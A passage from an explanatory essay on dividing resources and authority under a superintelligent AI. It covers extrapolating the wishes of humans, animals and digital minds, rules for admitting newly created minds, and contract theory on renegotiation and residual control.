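Yudkowsky saw that his proposal could harm beings whose wishes the AI doesn't consult. Suppose 80% of people would remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might support a rule that lets anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent conscious beings. The rule would pass because it wouldn't harm the people whose wishes the AI consults, apart from upsetting the 20% who care about fairness.

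He called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He was willing to consider a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not change its plans.

On Arbital he suggests a more elaborate check. The AI would separately extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and use them only to approve or reject the plan based on everyone's wishes. If the plan failed this check, the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the new plan also failed, the AI would shut down.

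This check might well save the tortured minds, but only if the contributors would care about them. If the contributors were as indifferent as the two countries, the AI would carry out the original plan.

### Including every sentient being

Moret argued in 2023 that the AI should instead extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings (those that can have good or bad experiences), including animals and any sentient digital minds. The AI would work with models of their minds, so it could estimate what a squirrel would want if it were cleverer without changing the actual squirrel.

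Moret's argument starts from the premise that almost everyone would object if an AI extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive whose company builds it, or only the wishes of men. If the AI could consult everyone, nobody else should have to depend on the chance that the chief executive might become generous after enough reflection, or that men might care about women as much as about themselves. Moret thinks animals and digital minds would be in the same position if the AI consulted only humans.

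Beings nobody represented when the goals were agreed may be in an even worse position than women would be if only men were consulted. People tend to care more about those who resemble them, and they already keep huge numbers of animals in terrible conditions on factory farms for little more than the taste of meat. If men had treated women that way throughout history, a proposal to consult only men would look more dangerous than it does now.

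Moret adds that the possible harm is enormous. People might spread wild animals to other planets because they love nature, though many of those animals could live mostly in pain. They might run detailed simulations of history or evolution that contain suffering minds, or an AI might use simple programs that suffer as parts of itself. Copying digital minds takes few resources, and they may be unable to escape or to show that they are in pain. So even a small chance that humans would neglect them could matter a great deal.

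Moret holds that a being should be included if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient, even without proof.

Beings who don't exist yet are harder to include. Suppose the AI were scored on how well it satisfied the wishes of whoever existed after it acted, added up across all of them. If it serves 100 people who are each half satisfied, it scores 50. It could score 10,000 by neglecting those people, creating 10,000 minds that want only to count to ten, and letting them do so.

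Moret avoids this by having the AI act, at each moment, on the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist then. Existing beings therefore control which new ones the AI creates. Their extrapolated selves would know that every new being gains influence as soon as it exists, so they would not let the AI fill the world with minds that want only to count.

The rule protects beings only once they exist. If the AI considers running a simulation whose inhabitants would suffer, those inhabitants don't yet count, so the AI might start it. Once they exist, their wish not to suffer may force the AI to stop. Moret accepts that harmful projects might begin this way, but expects that the AI would almost certainly end the suffering. Even so, the AI would act too late to help a mind that lasts only a second.

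### Objections that Moret considers

Predators want to kill, and extrapolating their wishes might give the AI violent goals. Moret replies that the AI would also take the wishes of their prey into account. The wish to avoid intense suffering is probably the strongest that any being can have, so it should outweigh the predators' wish to kill.

Another worry is that including animals would be undemocratic, because most people would vote against it. Moret answers that this assumes only humans are entitled to a say. On one theory of democracy, everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to influence it, and a superintelligence would affect animals as well as people. If it is unkind to leave out infants because they are powerless, it is also unkind to leave out animals for that reason. Simplicity is not a sufficient reason to include only humans, since consulting a single person would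 be simpler still.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that extrapolation would amount to replacing humanity with an enhanced version of itself. Moret replies that the AI would change only its models of people and animals. It would alter the beings themselves only if their extrapolated selves wanted that, and could do so gradually enough that they remained the same individuals.

Moret is less sure that anyone should try to build such an AI. An AI that values digital minds might create vast numbers of them, and if it misjudged what makes them suffer, the result could be worse than if it had ignored them. A programming error might make it pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants. People who prefer a humans-only version might also resist so fiercely that animals end up worse off. So the argument gives a strong reason to include all sentient beings, but other reasons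 could outweigh it.

### What critics say about ants and infants

Extrapolation works best for someone like Fred, who already has a goal and is wrong about a fact. A simple animal may have no comparable goal. Moret thinks every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. But an AI can't infer from an ant's desire for less pain what the ant would think about using distant galaxies, and an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant. The AI's designers would have to choose how to extend the ant's mind, and their choice might determine the answer.

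Yudkowsky noticed the same difficulty with human infants. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should grow into an ordinary adult, since that plan comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated only from the infant's mind might produce a very powerful infant. He would therefore let other people's wishes influence how the infant develops. Someone could do the same for animals, but then people's wishes would determine what the animals "want", and the animals would again depend on how much humans care.

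Population sizes are also a problem. There are about 20 quadrillion ants and 8 billion people, so if each had an equal say, ants would outnumber humans by 2.5 million to one. The AI could reduce each ant's influence according to how likely it is to be sentient and how strong its interests would be. But even with a 1% chance of sentience and interests one-thousandth as strong as a person's, ants would together have 25 times as much influence as humanity. A small change in either estimate could shift control of the future from one species to another.

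Critics also object that the argument assumes the moral claim in dispute. Consulting only men is wrong because women matter for their own sake. The comparison supports including animals only if they matter for their own sake too, and someone who doubts that has no reason to accept the comparison.

The argument can still persuade people who agree that animals matter but assume that consulting humans would be enough to protect them, because it gives them reasons to fear that humanity's extrapolated wishes will be less kind than their own. It is much less persuasive to anyone who thinks animals matter only because, and only as much as, humans care about them.

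A commenter on *Moral Alignment*, an online essay that calls for AI to benefit all sentient beings, defended the humans-only group on different grounds. The commenter argued that the group should consist of those who have to cooperate to get a safe AI built, and that moral status has nothing to do with choosing whose wishes to extrapolate. On this view, the group includes people who love animals, so their concern for animals would be among the wishes extrapolated.

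Another commenter replied that if cooperation is the test, powerful people such as heads of state and the staff of AI companies will get far more weight than everyone else. He knew of no bargain that had ever given everyone in the world an equal say. The first commenter still thought an equal say was the best proposal, because people can agree on a simple rule and check that the AI follows it. If they haggle over anything more complicated, they may race each other to build the AI first.

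The need to cooperate explains why animals would be left out, but not why infants should be included, or why a company that could finish the AI alone should consult anybody else. Anyone who wants those people included for their own sake is relying on a moral argument, and must explain why it applies only to humans.

### Paying for better treatment

Parties might not need to give new claimants standing if enough of the existing parties care about them. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority who do care could bargain with the majority and greatly improve those minds' lives, provided the improvements take few resources.

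Suppose the majority owns 99 of the world's 100 units of resources and uses digital workers everywhere, while a concerned minority owns the remaining unit. If treating the workers well uses up 0.5% of the majority's resources, the minority can cover all 0.495 units and keep about half of what it has. If good treatment uses up 10%, or 9.9 units, the minority could give up everything it owns and protect only about a tenth of the workers.

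On Arbital, Yudkowsky is similarly hopeful about animals. He doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals once superintelligence exists, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. This is plausible for meat, if an AI can make an identical substitute. But Moret points out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that an AI might find it useful for the same reason. If miserable digital minds worked much better than happy ones, their owners would demand a lot in return for treating them well.

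Mild concern for the workers may not be enough to protect them. Suppose the scientific country cares a little about them, with c at 0.01. If good treatment lowers each country's score from 80 to 79, the scientific country values the well-treated option at 79 + 10, or 89, and the miserable one at 80 − 10, or 70. The devout country gives up only one point, so both the Nash solution and the equal-weight sum now select good treatment. But if good treatment left each country with 55 instead of 79, the scientific country would value it at 65, which is less than 70, and would choose the miserable option despite caring about the workers.

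The minority also needs resources and permission to spend them. If a few people hold all the power, it may be that none of them cares. MacAskill and Moorhouse's warning about majority bans applies here too, since a majority could forbid the arrangements that the minority wants to pay for. And the minority can't buy protection for a mind without knowing that the mind exists or is suffering.

Many mistreated groups have won better treatment by protesting and going on strike. Forethought notes that chickens can't do this, though people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Digital minds designed never to complain couldn't do it either.

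Paying people to relieve suffering can also encourage them to cause more of it. One of Forethought's examples of a moral trade is paying someone to set a caged bird free. If buyers keep coming, the seller has a reason to catch more birds. Similarly, someone could create miserable minds to charge others for relieving them.

The fallback if bargaining fails also matters. In one version of the moral parliament, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. On Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how dangerous this is. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1, a random dictator gives the other 99% an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to hand over every resource in return for a promise that nobody creates the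 hell, which would leave them with 0.

Even when payment stops a harm, the people who object to the harm are the ones who have to pay. In 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and set aside £20 million to compensate the slave owners. The people they had enslaved received none of it. Yudkowsky defends a milder version of this on Arbital. He thinks that if most people don't care about animals, it is fair that those who do should have to use some of their own influence to protect them. From the animals' point of view, their safety shouldn't depend on someone giving something up in exchange for it.

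If the AI gave weight to digital workers' interests directly, they would not need a wealthy ally. But the parties would have to decide which machines have interests, and a mistake could give influence to billions of programs that feel nothing. T would see that as giving the future to things that cannot benefit from it. W would be just as worried about denying influence to programs that do feel.

### Current opinion on digital minds

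Parties who had to decide today would have little evidence. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, 20% that they will exist by 2030, and 65% by 2100. These figures are opinions, and people who study digital minds may be unusually inclined to take the idea seriously. The experts also expected wide public disagreement about whether digital minds exist and what they are owed.

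AI developers do not claim to know whether their models are conscious or matter morally. In its published specification, OpenAI instructed its models in 2025 not to state confidently that they are conscious or that they aren't. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic describes their moral status as deeply uncertain and says it isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient.

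In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have interests of their own. This costs the company very little, so it isn't evidence of how much a developer would give up for its models if treating them well became expensive.

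## Rules for admitting new claimants

Parties who want to provide for minds that don't exist yet have to decide what each newcomer will receive. Giving newcomers nothing can leave them destitute, but giving each an equal share can let whoever creates the most newcomers take nearly everything.

Suppose T and W have five members each and divide 100 units of resources equally per head, so each member gets 10 units and each group gets 50. The AI then learns to copy minds, and each of W's members makes 18 digital copies of herself. W now has 95 of the 100 heads and 95 units, while T has fallen from 50 units to 5, although nobody has broken the agreement. W's original members drop from 10 units to 1 each, but W wants wellbeing wherever it occurs, so it counts the copies' 90 units as a gain.

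T could make 90 copies of its own. That would restore each side's share to half, but the 190 claimants would have to live on about 0.53 units each. T wanted human life to stay recognisable, yet it would have filled the world with copies to protect its share.

Winning a vote takes even fewer copies. Under majority rule, a single copy turns a 5–5 tie into a 6–5 win for W. A two-thirds majority takes five copies, and a nine-tenths majority takes 40.

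The number of people in human families also changes, but slowly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that people can copy digital minds as fast as they can supply the hardware, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Welfare payments would run into the same problem as shares and votes. An equal basic income would have to shrink as the population grew, until it no longer kept a human alive. If the state instead spent its budget to buy the most life, it would fund a year of a digital mind's life before a day of a human's.

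### Four rules and two kinds of newcomer

A rule that handles W's copies well may treat other newcomers badly. Suppose W makes no copies, but researchers discover that 90 AI systems already running hospitals and power stations are sentient. Nobody made them to win resources or votes, and the company that built them has closed.

T and W could choose among four rules:

- Each founding party keeps a fixed share, and newcomers live on whatever a founder gives them.
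- Everyone gets an equal share per head, including newcomers.
- Whoever creates a mind must endow it with enough for a decent life, which here means 0.5 units.
- T and W set aside 20 units at signing, and trustees hold this reserve for newcomers.

| Rule | After W makes 90 copies | After the discovery about the 90 AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed shares | T 50, W 50, copies only what W gives them | T 50, W 50, AI systems 0 |
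| Equal shares per head | T 5, W's original members 5, copies 90 | T 5, W 5, AI systems 90 |
| Creators must endow | T 50, W's original members 5, copies 45 | T 50, W 50, AI systems 0 |
| Reserve | T 40, W's original members 40, copies up to 20 | T 40, W 40, AI systems 20 |

Fixed shares protect T completely and give W no reason to make copies just to gain resources. But they also allow a founder to create minds, put them to work and give them nothing.

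The US Congress set up something similar in 1971, when it settled the land claims of Alaska Natives. GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012) explains that newly created corporations received about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion. Alaska Natives alive on 18 December 1971 could become shareholders, but those born later could at first get shares only by inheriting them. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes a man named Gatten, who had ten shares from his mother. His local corporation offered home sites to its original shareholders but not to him. He had inherited two lots without road access, and when he tried to exchange one, the only lots available were next to a sewage lagoon.

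Newcomers do best under equal shares per head, but this rule rewards copying. It also gives the founders a strong reason to deny that the AI systems are sentient, because each side would lose 45 of its 50 units by admitting it.

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on creating digital minds with a thought experiment in which humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably require parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people would accept such rules for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

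If W has to endow its copies from its own share, T loses nothing. The copies benefit only if they are free to keep what they receive, since loyal copies might give it back to W. The rule gives W an incentive to make minds that need very little, or to make none.

But the AI systems get nothing from a company that no longer exists. In their later list of propositions, Bostrom and Shulman say an AI's creators include anyone who causes a particular instance of it to exist, as well as the original developer. If T and W had each started half of the systems, each would owe 22.5 units for having unknowingly created sentient beings. Any company that might owe such a debt has a reason not to investigate whether its systems are sentient.

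The reserve caps W's gain from copying at 20 units. It also gives each AI system 0.22 units, which is less than half of what it needs.

Combining the two rules would work better than using either alone. Creators would endow the minds they knowingly make, and the reserve would support minds whose makers are gone or could not have known they were making them. In the example, W's copies would get nothing from the reserve, which would leave more for claimants such as the AI systems. But W might set up a company to make the copies and then let it go bankrupt, so the rule would have to treat W as the copies' creator.

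### Keeping copies from deciding elections

Endowments don't stop W from gaining votes by making copies. W gives up 0.5 units to make one copy and gains a majority, which may be worth far more. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the one-person-one-vote rule or regulate the creation of such minds.

One change Shulman and Bostrom suggest is that anyone who duplicates herself might have to share her vote with her copies. Each member of W and each of her 18 copies would then have one nineteenth of a vote, and the two sides would stay level at five votes each. But the copies go on to lead separate lives, and one who comes to agree with T after thirty years would still have only a nineteenth of a vote because her original duplicated herself.

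This is in tension with a principle that Bostrom and Shulman propose for consideration, that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist. They reply that equal status does not always require equal treatment. For instance, the law might limit the political power of copies that somebody mass-produced illegally, to discourage others from doing the same.

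Another approach is to choose a voting rule under which extra copies make no difference. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) study online votes in which one person might vote under several names. They require that nobody can gain by repeating their vote and that nobody can lose by voting. Under these conditions, a repeated vote can neither help nor hurt the person who casts it, so it never changes the result.

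So if W's 95 voters all want to change a law and T's five all want to keep it, the result must be the same as if each side had one voter. The rule then has to favour either changing the law or keeping it. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule meeting their conditions can treat all the options alike when voters may have any strict ranking of them. One possible rule keeps the law unless everyone votes to change it. This would protect T, but it would also let any single voter block a change to any law.

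Wagman and Conitzer (2014) show that some of the negative results in this field disappear if each extra identity costs something. This supports charging people who make copies, although the charge has to be large compared with what a vote is worth. The comparison with false names is limited, however, because W's member and her copies may be 19 people rather than one person voting under 19 names, and ignoring 18 of them could be unjust.

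Vote sharing doesn't work for the AI systems, because they have no original whose vote they could share. If every claimant had one vote, the AI systems would have 90 of the 100 votes. T and W could instead give them a fixed number of votes as a group, but the founders are tied at five votes each, so even a single vote would decide every question on which T and W disagreed.

T and W could reduce the stakes by voting only on how to spend the proposed tax for shared goods. If the tax took a tenth of each side's half, 95 votes would give W's side control of only 10 units, 5 of which it had contributed.

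### Minds that gain more from the same resources

The value of a 20-unit reserve to newcomers depends on what they can do with it. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being far better than any human at turning resources into its own wellbeing. They argue that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in many ways.

Digital minds may need far fewer resources than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware might also let a mind experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

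Such minds might also enjoy life more. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers would not need to copy that imbalance, and might design minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human pains.

If wellbeing means getting what one wants, creating minds with high wellbeing could be even easier. An engineer could build a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would say that satisfying such an odd wish doesn't add to wellbeing, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could also create easily satisfied minds with more familiar wishes, such as for friendship and knowledge.

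No one has built a super-beneficiary, and several of these arguments depend on disputed theories of wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom find the overall case fairly robust because only one of the routes has to work. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that they conflate one mind that benefits enormously with a large population whose total benefit is enormous. The difference matters to T and W because a rule that gives every mind an equal share gives a large population a large total share, but gives a single extraordinary mind no more than anyone else.

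Suppose each unit of resources produces 1 unit of wellbeing for a founder and 1,000 for a super-beneficiary. The reserve could produce 20,000 units of wellbeing, compared with 80 from everything the founders keep. T would think this more than generous. W would point out that each further unit of resources moved into the reserve would add a net 999 units of wellbeing. On a simple utilitarian view, the founders should hand over everything, so to keep anything they would need some other reason to limit the reserve.

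The trustees would also have to decide how to divide the reserve. Suppose the claimants are the 90 AI systems, which gain as much from each unit as humans do, and ten super-beneficiaries. Dividing the 20 units equally gives each claimant 0.2 units, which produces 18 units of wellbeing for the AI systems and 2,000 for the super-beneficiaries. If the trustees maximise total wellbeing, the super-beneficiaries get all 20 units and the AI systems get nothing. Guaranteeing each AI system 0.1 units would use 9 units and reduce total wellbeing from 20,000 to about 11,000.

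T and W could also reverse the reserve, fixing the founders' share and leaving the rest to newcomers. Shulman and Bostrom consider a policy of giving 99.99% of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. In their later propositions, they also say there is a plausible case for letting existing humanity control a larger fraction, such as 10%.

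T is easily satisfied, so such a division would suit it for as long as the division lasted. But the founders would be a tiny minority, and the newcomers might later vote to take the founders' share. T might therefore want a veto over the creation of super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims would outweigh their own. W would consider such a veto a terrible waste, since super-beneficiaries are the minds it most wants to exist.

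### A reserve that ran short

American compensation funds for asbestos victims have to save money for people who don't yet know they are ill. Asbestos is a mineral that builders once used widely for fireproofing, and the diseases it causes usually take decades to appear. About 100 companies sued over asbestos have gone bankrupt. As GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) describes, US law lets such a company transfer its liabilities and some of its assets to a trust, which pays present and future victims. Between 1988 and 2010, these trusts paid about 3.3 million claims, worth $17.5 billion.

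The trusts can't pay claims in full. They pay a set percentage of each claim so that something is left for later claimants (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). But if a trust sets the percentage too high, later claimants receive less. Lederer (2005) testified to the US Senate that the Manville Trust received all of its roughly $2.2 billion in 1988 and had received more than 690,000 claims by September 2005. It paid 10% of each claim until 2000. In 2001, because more claims were arriving, it cut the rate to 5% for people who had filed since about October 2000.

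Trustees for digital minds would find it harder to forecast the number of claimants than asbestos trustees did. Estimates of how many Americans had encountered asbestos range from 27 million to 100 million, but nobody could add to past exposures to get money from a trust. A reserve for new minds might lead people to create more of them, so it needs the rule that creators pay for the minds they make. T and W could also pay a percentage of their future gains into the reserve instead of a single sum at signing. The reserve would then grow with the founders' wealth, though not necessarily with the number of claimants.

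### Who decides that a mind counts

Under a reserve, the founders lose nothing more by recognising the AI systems, because they have already given up the 20 units. This holds only if unused resources never return to them. If T and W could divide whatever was left, each would gain 10 units by making sure no newcomer ever qualified.

Existing owners sometimes admit newcomers at their own expense, as shareholders of some Alaskan corporations have done. Congress later let shareholders vote to issue shares to people born after the 1971 cutoff, even though this could reduce the shareholders' own dividends. By 2012, shareholders of five of the 13 regional corporations had voted to issue these shares, according to GAO. Sealaska's shareholders did so in 2007 and later dropped a requirement that these newcomers have at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry, according to Sealaska's *Update About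 Ineligible Descendants*.

In the four decades after the settlement, most regional corporations did not open their shares to people born after it. Many of those asking for shares were the shareholders' own children and grandchildren, and nobody doubted that they were people, so digital minds could expect less sympathy.

Asking the minds themselves may not help. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, a hypothetical digital mind much like an ordinary adult human. Her maker wants to avoid annoying its customers, so it doesn't let her develop or express political views. She also can't vote, own property or make contracts for herself. If the trustees asked Emma whether she wanted a vote, her answer might reflect her maker's business aims more than her own interests.

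Bostrom and Shulman worry that copies of an unusually compliant mind could form an enormous exploited underclass. W could do the opposite and design minds that demand as much as possible from the reserve. Trustees would need evidence that doesn't depend on what a mind says, such as how it works internally, but people disagree about which internal workings make a mind sentient.

Shulman and Bostrom are less sure that it is wrong to design minds that support a particular arrangement. They suggest that a compromise might stay stable if a large majority of digital minds were happy and wanted to protect humans. They recognise that many people would object to engineering children this way, but note that a programmer must give a digital mind some preferences, because there is no natural default to leave alone. A digital mind might also hold the preference without the inner conflict that an engineered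 child could suffer. Even if these differences make the design permissible, the minds' support would not be independent evidence that the arrangement was fair to them.

Recognition can be partial. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and even sue humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The trustees could therefore protect a mind from cruelty on fairly weak evidence, but require stronger evidence before giving it resources or a vote. T would lose little if the trustees protected an unfeeling program from torture, but could lose a great deal if they gave a billion such programs the vote.

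### What trustees can and can't do

The main argument for trustees is that the claimants can't defend themselves. Bostrom and Shulman compare existing AI systems to infants and most non-human animals, which depend on humans to advocate for them. They recommend that at least the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, and that this role become more independent over time.

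The asbestos trusts go further by giving future victims their own representative. A court appoints this person, who must approve the plan for distributing the money. Current victims want larger payments now, and the representative tries to save enough for people who will fall ill later. T and W could copy this by having one trustee represent minds that already exist and another represent those that don't exist yet.

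People who represent those who can't speak for themselves usually depend on someone else for their jobs. The Swiss canton of Zurich used to pay a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases. In 2010 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such lawyers nationwide, and Zurich then abolished its own. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended.

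T and W could have the AI stop anyone from dismissing the trustees, but then nobody could remove bad ones. GAO found that neither the courts nor the federal government oversees asbestos trusts, though the trusts generally send a bankruptcy court an annual financial report. An asbestos victim who gets too little can complain, and a child whose guardian wastes her money may sue when she grows up. But a digital mind that the trustees wrongly reject may never learn that the reserve exists.

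Trustees might be able to correct some of these mistakes if the rejected minds still exist in storage. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest that spending around 0.1% of the budget on this may be reasonable. If the trustees turned down the 90 AI systems and later changed their minds, they could restart the systems and give them what they should have had. That wouldn't undo anything the systems had suffered in the meantime, and it would work only if the trustees hadn't spent the whole reserve.

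## Leaving gaps to be renegotiated, and who decides meanwhile

T and W could spend years writing rules about newcomers, new resources and harmful uses of a share, and the AI could still find something that none of the rules covers. They could instead sign a short agreement, leave gaps in it on purpose, and renegotiate whenever something new turns up. But the AI will keep acting while they talk. Somebody has to decide what it does in the meantime, and whoever decides will have a much stronger bargaining position.

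### Who decides what a contract leaves open

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do in every possible situation. Real contracts almost never do this, and lack of foresight is only one reason. A customer and a builder may both know that the builder did careless work, but if neither can prove it in court, a clause about carelessness is useless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that parties who expect to learn more may also deliberately leave a question open and bargain over it later.

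Someone still has to decide what the contract leaves open. In a theory that the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s onwards, the owner of an asset is whoever holds this residual control. The owner of a machine, for example, can use it in any way that neither the law nor a contract forbids.

Residual control affects what people do long before anyone notices a gap. Suppose W could spend 30 units of resources on research leading to a discovery worth 50 to W, and T could spend 6 on research leading to one worth 10 to T. Neither can describe its discovery in advance, so they can't agree now on terms for using it. The party that controls the AI can use its own discovery freely, while the other has to give up half of its gain to get permission.

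| Who controls the AI | W's net gain if it does the research | T's net gain if it does the research | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 50 − 30 = 20 | 5 − 6 = −1, so T doesn't bother | 20 |
| T | 25 − 30 = −5, so W doesn't bother | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| Both, and each needs the other's permission | −5, so W doesn't bother | −1, so T doesn't bother | 0 |

By the time W asks T for permission, it has already spent its 30 units and can't get them back. T can therefore demand half of the 50, as if the discovery had cost nothing. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

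Under the theory, control should go to the party whose investments add most to the total, which here is W. In business, W might buy control from T for 10 units, and both would do better than if T had kept it. T would be far more careful about selling control of a powerful AI, because whoever controls a superintelligence might be able to do almost anything the agreement doesn't forbid, while the buyer of a factory can do only limited harm with it.

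Relying on an agreement can also weaken a party. Suppose T and W produce 100 units a year by working together through the AI, and could produce 30 each without it. If they split the extra 40 equally, each gets 50. T could save 8 units a year by closing its own power stations and letting the AI supply everything, but it could then produce only 10 alone. If W can then reopen the agreement, they have 108 units to divide, 68 more than they could produce separately. Splitting those 68 equally gives T 44 and W 64. T would lose 6 units by making the partnership more productive, so it would be wiser to keep its power stations. By the same reasoning, T and W might each keep weapons they no longer needed.

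### What the AI does during the talks

The terms of an old contract influence any new one, because they determine what each side gets if the talks fail. In the earlier digital minds example, a compromise gave T and W 0.7 each, and then the AI found an option worth 10 to W and nothing to T. Suppose their agreement doesn't cover digital minds, the AI can choose by lottery, and they renegotiate using the Nash solution.

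| What happens if the talks fail | W gets from the new deal | T gets from the new deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI keeps to the old compromise | 1.85 | 0.82 |
| The AI stops working for either party | 5 | 0.5 |
| An arbitrator is equally likely to keep the old compromise or let W go ahead | 5.9 | 0.41 |
| W runs the AI and does as it likes | 10 | 0 |

So a clause about the negotiation period can matter more to T than everything else it signed. If the parties forget that clause too, whoever is running the AI has residual control.

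T would want the AI to leave a new option alone until both parties agree. W would object that T could then refuse forever, or demand large concessions in return for its consent. A time limit would help W, but perhaps too much, because a patient W could just wait, say, ten years and then go ahead.

The parties might let W try the new option on a small scale. That would work well for a crop or a medicine, but less well for digital minds. If the AI waits and the parties later decide to go ahead, W has lost some time. If the AI makes a million minds and the parties later decide against them, the parties must either support those minds or end them.

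Even a veto may not give T much control. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. T might have the right to reject the AI's plans while W employs all the engineers who understand them. T could demand a full explanation of every plan, but the model suggests that W might then look for fewer new options, because people put less effort into finding things out when someone else has both the right and the knowledge to overrule them.

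### Contracts about payoffs

T and W wouldn't need to renegotiate if they could write a contract about options they can't describe. Maskin and Tirole think this is often possible, as in the earlier example of a company that pays a laboratory for an invention. The parties can number the future options instead of describing them, and agree which combination of payoffs they want in each case. Once they learn what the options are, they match each one to a number.

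A court can't see how much each party values an option, so the parties could lie about it. Maskin and Tirole solve this by having the contract set up a procedure in which the parties propose actions and perhaps make claims about their own payoffs. The right procedure gives each party a reason to tell the truth. Their irrelevance theorem is that, under certain conditions, the parties do as well as if they could have described every option in advance. Maskin (2002) stresses that this claim is limited. Parties may still fall short of a contract that covers everything, but not because they can't describe the future.

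One important condition is that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Suppose the laboratory's invention will be worth 100 to the company and nothing to anyone else, the research costs 60, and the contract lets the company either buy the invention for 90 or refuse it and pay nothing. If they can't renegotiate, the company buys, because it gains 10. If they can, the company refuses and then offers to negotiate a new price. The laboratory has no other buyer, so they split the 100 equally and the price falls to 50. The laboratory foresees that this won't cover the 60 it would spend on research, so it never starts.

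Hart and Moore's reply to the irrelevance theorem depends on the parties being unable to rule out renegotiation. In their model, a buyer and a seller know they will want to trade one of many possible goods, but can't tell which. The good named in the contract will probably be the wrong one, so they will have to renegotiate. As the number of possible goods grows, the best contract becomes hardly better than none. Maskin and Tirole think it odd to assume that perfectly rational parties can't find a way to rule out renegotiation when doing so would help them both. They also show that in the usual models the theorem holds even with renegotiation if the parties are at least slightly averse to risk.

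An AI that could enforce agreements might strengthen Maskin and Tirole's argument. It could refuse to carry out any deal the company and the laboratory made after the company turned down the invention. But an AI that refused every later deal would bring back lock-in.

The theorem requires the parties to know, before they sign, which payoffs are possible and how likely each is, so it does not cover an option whose payoffs nobody foresaw. T had never considered an option worth 10 to W and nothing to itself. T and W could still adopt a rule that works for any payoffs, such as the Nash solution, and the AI could then apply it to the new option. But T couldn't tell whether this rule was better for T than equal gains or a fixed share of resources, because that depends on the payoffs it failed to foresee.

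### Rigid and flexible contracts in the laboratory

If T and W leave gaps, each may resent how the other fills them. Hart and Moore suggested in 2008 that people treat a contract as a guide to what they deserve. A seller whose contract fixes a price of $50 expects $50, but one whose contract allows anything from $50 to $100 may hope for $100 and feel cheated by $60. People who feel cheated may do the least the contract requires, which economists call shading.

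In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested this with students in Zurich who traded an imaginary product for real money. In each of 15 rounds, the computer put the students into new groups of two buyers and two sellers. A buyer first chose either a rigid contract, which fixed one price, or a flexible contract, which set only a minimum and let the buyer choose any price from there up to 140 points. The two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which determined the fixed price or the minimum.

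After the auction, the computer revealed the seller's cost, which had an 80% chance of being 20 points and a 20% chance of being 80. The fixed price in a rigid contract was never high enough to cover the higher cost, so in that case the two sides couldn't trade and got 10 points each. With a flexible contract, the buyer could raise the price and trade anyway. Finally, the seller chose the quality. A normal product was worth 140 points to the buyer and a poor one 100. A poor product cost the seller 5 points more to make, so nobody would make one just for money.

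If everyone cares only about money, the flexible contract is better for the buyer. Competition pushes the rigid contract's fixed price and the flexible contract's minimum price down to 35, the lowest the rules allow. Both contracts then give the buyer 105 points when the cost is low. When the cost is high, the flexible contract gives the buyer 45 points and the rigid one gives 10. On average, the buyer gets 93 points from the flexible contract and 86 from the rigid one.

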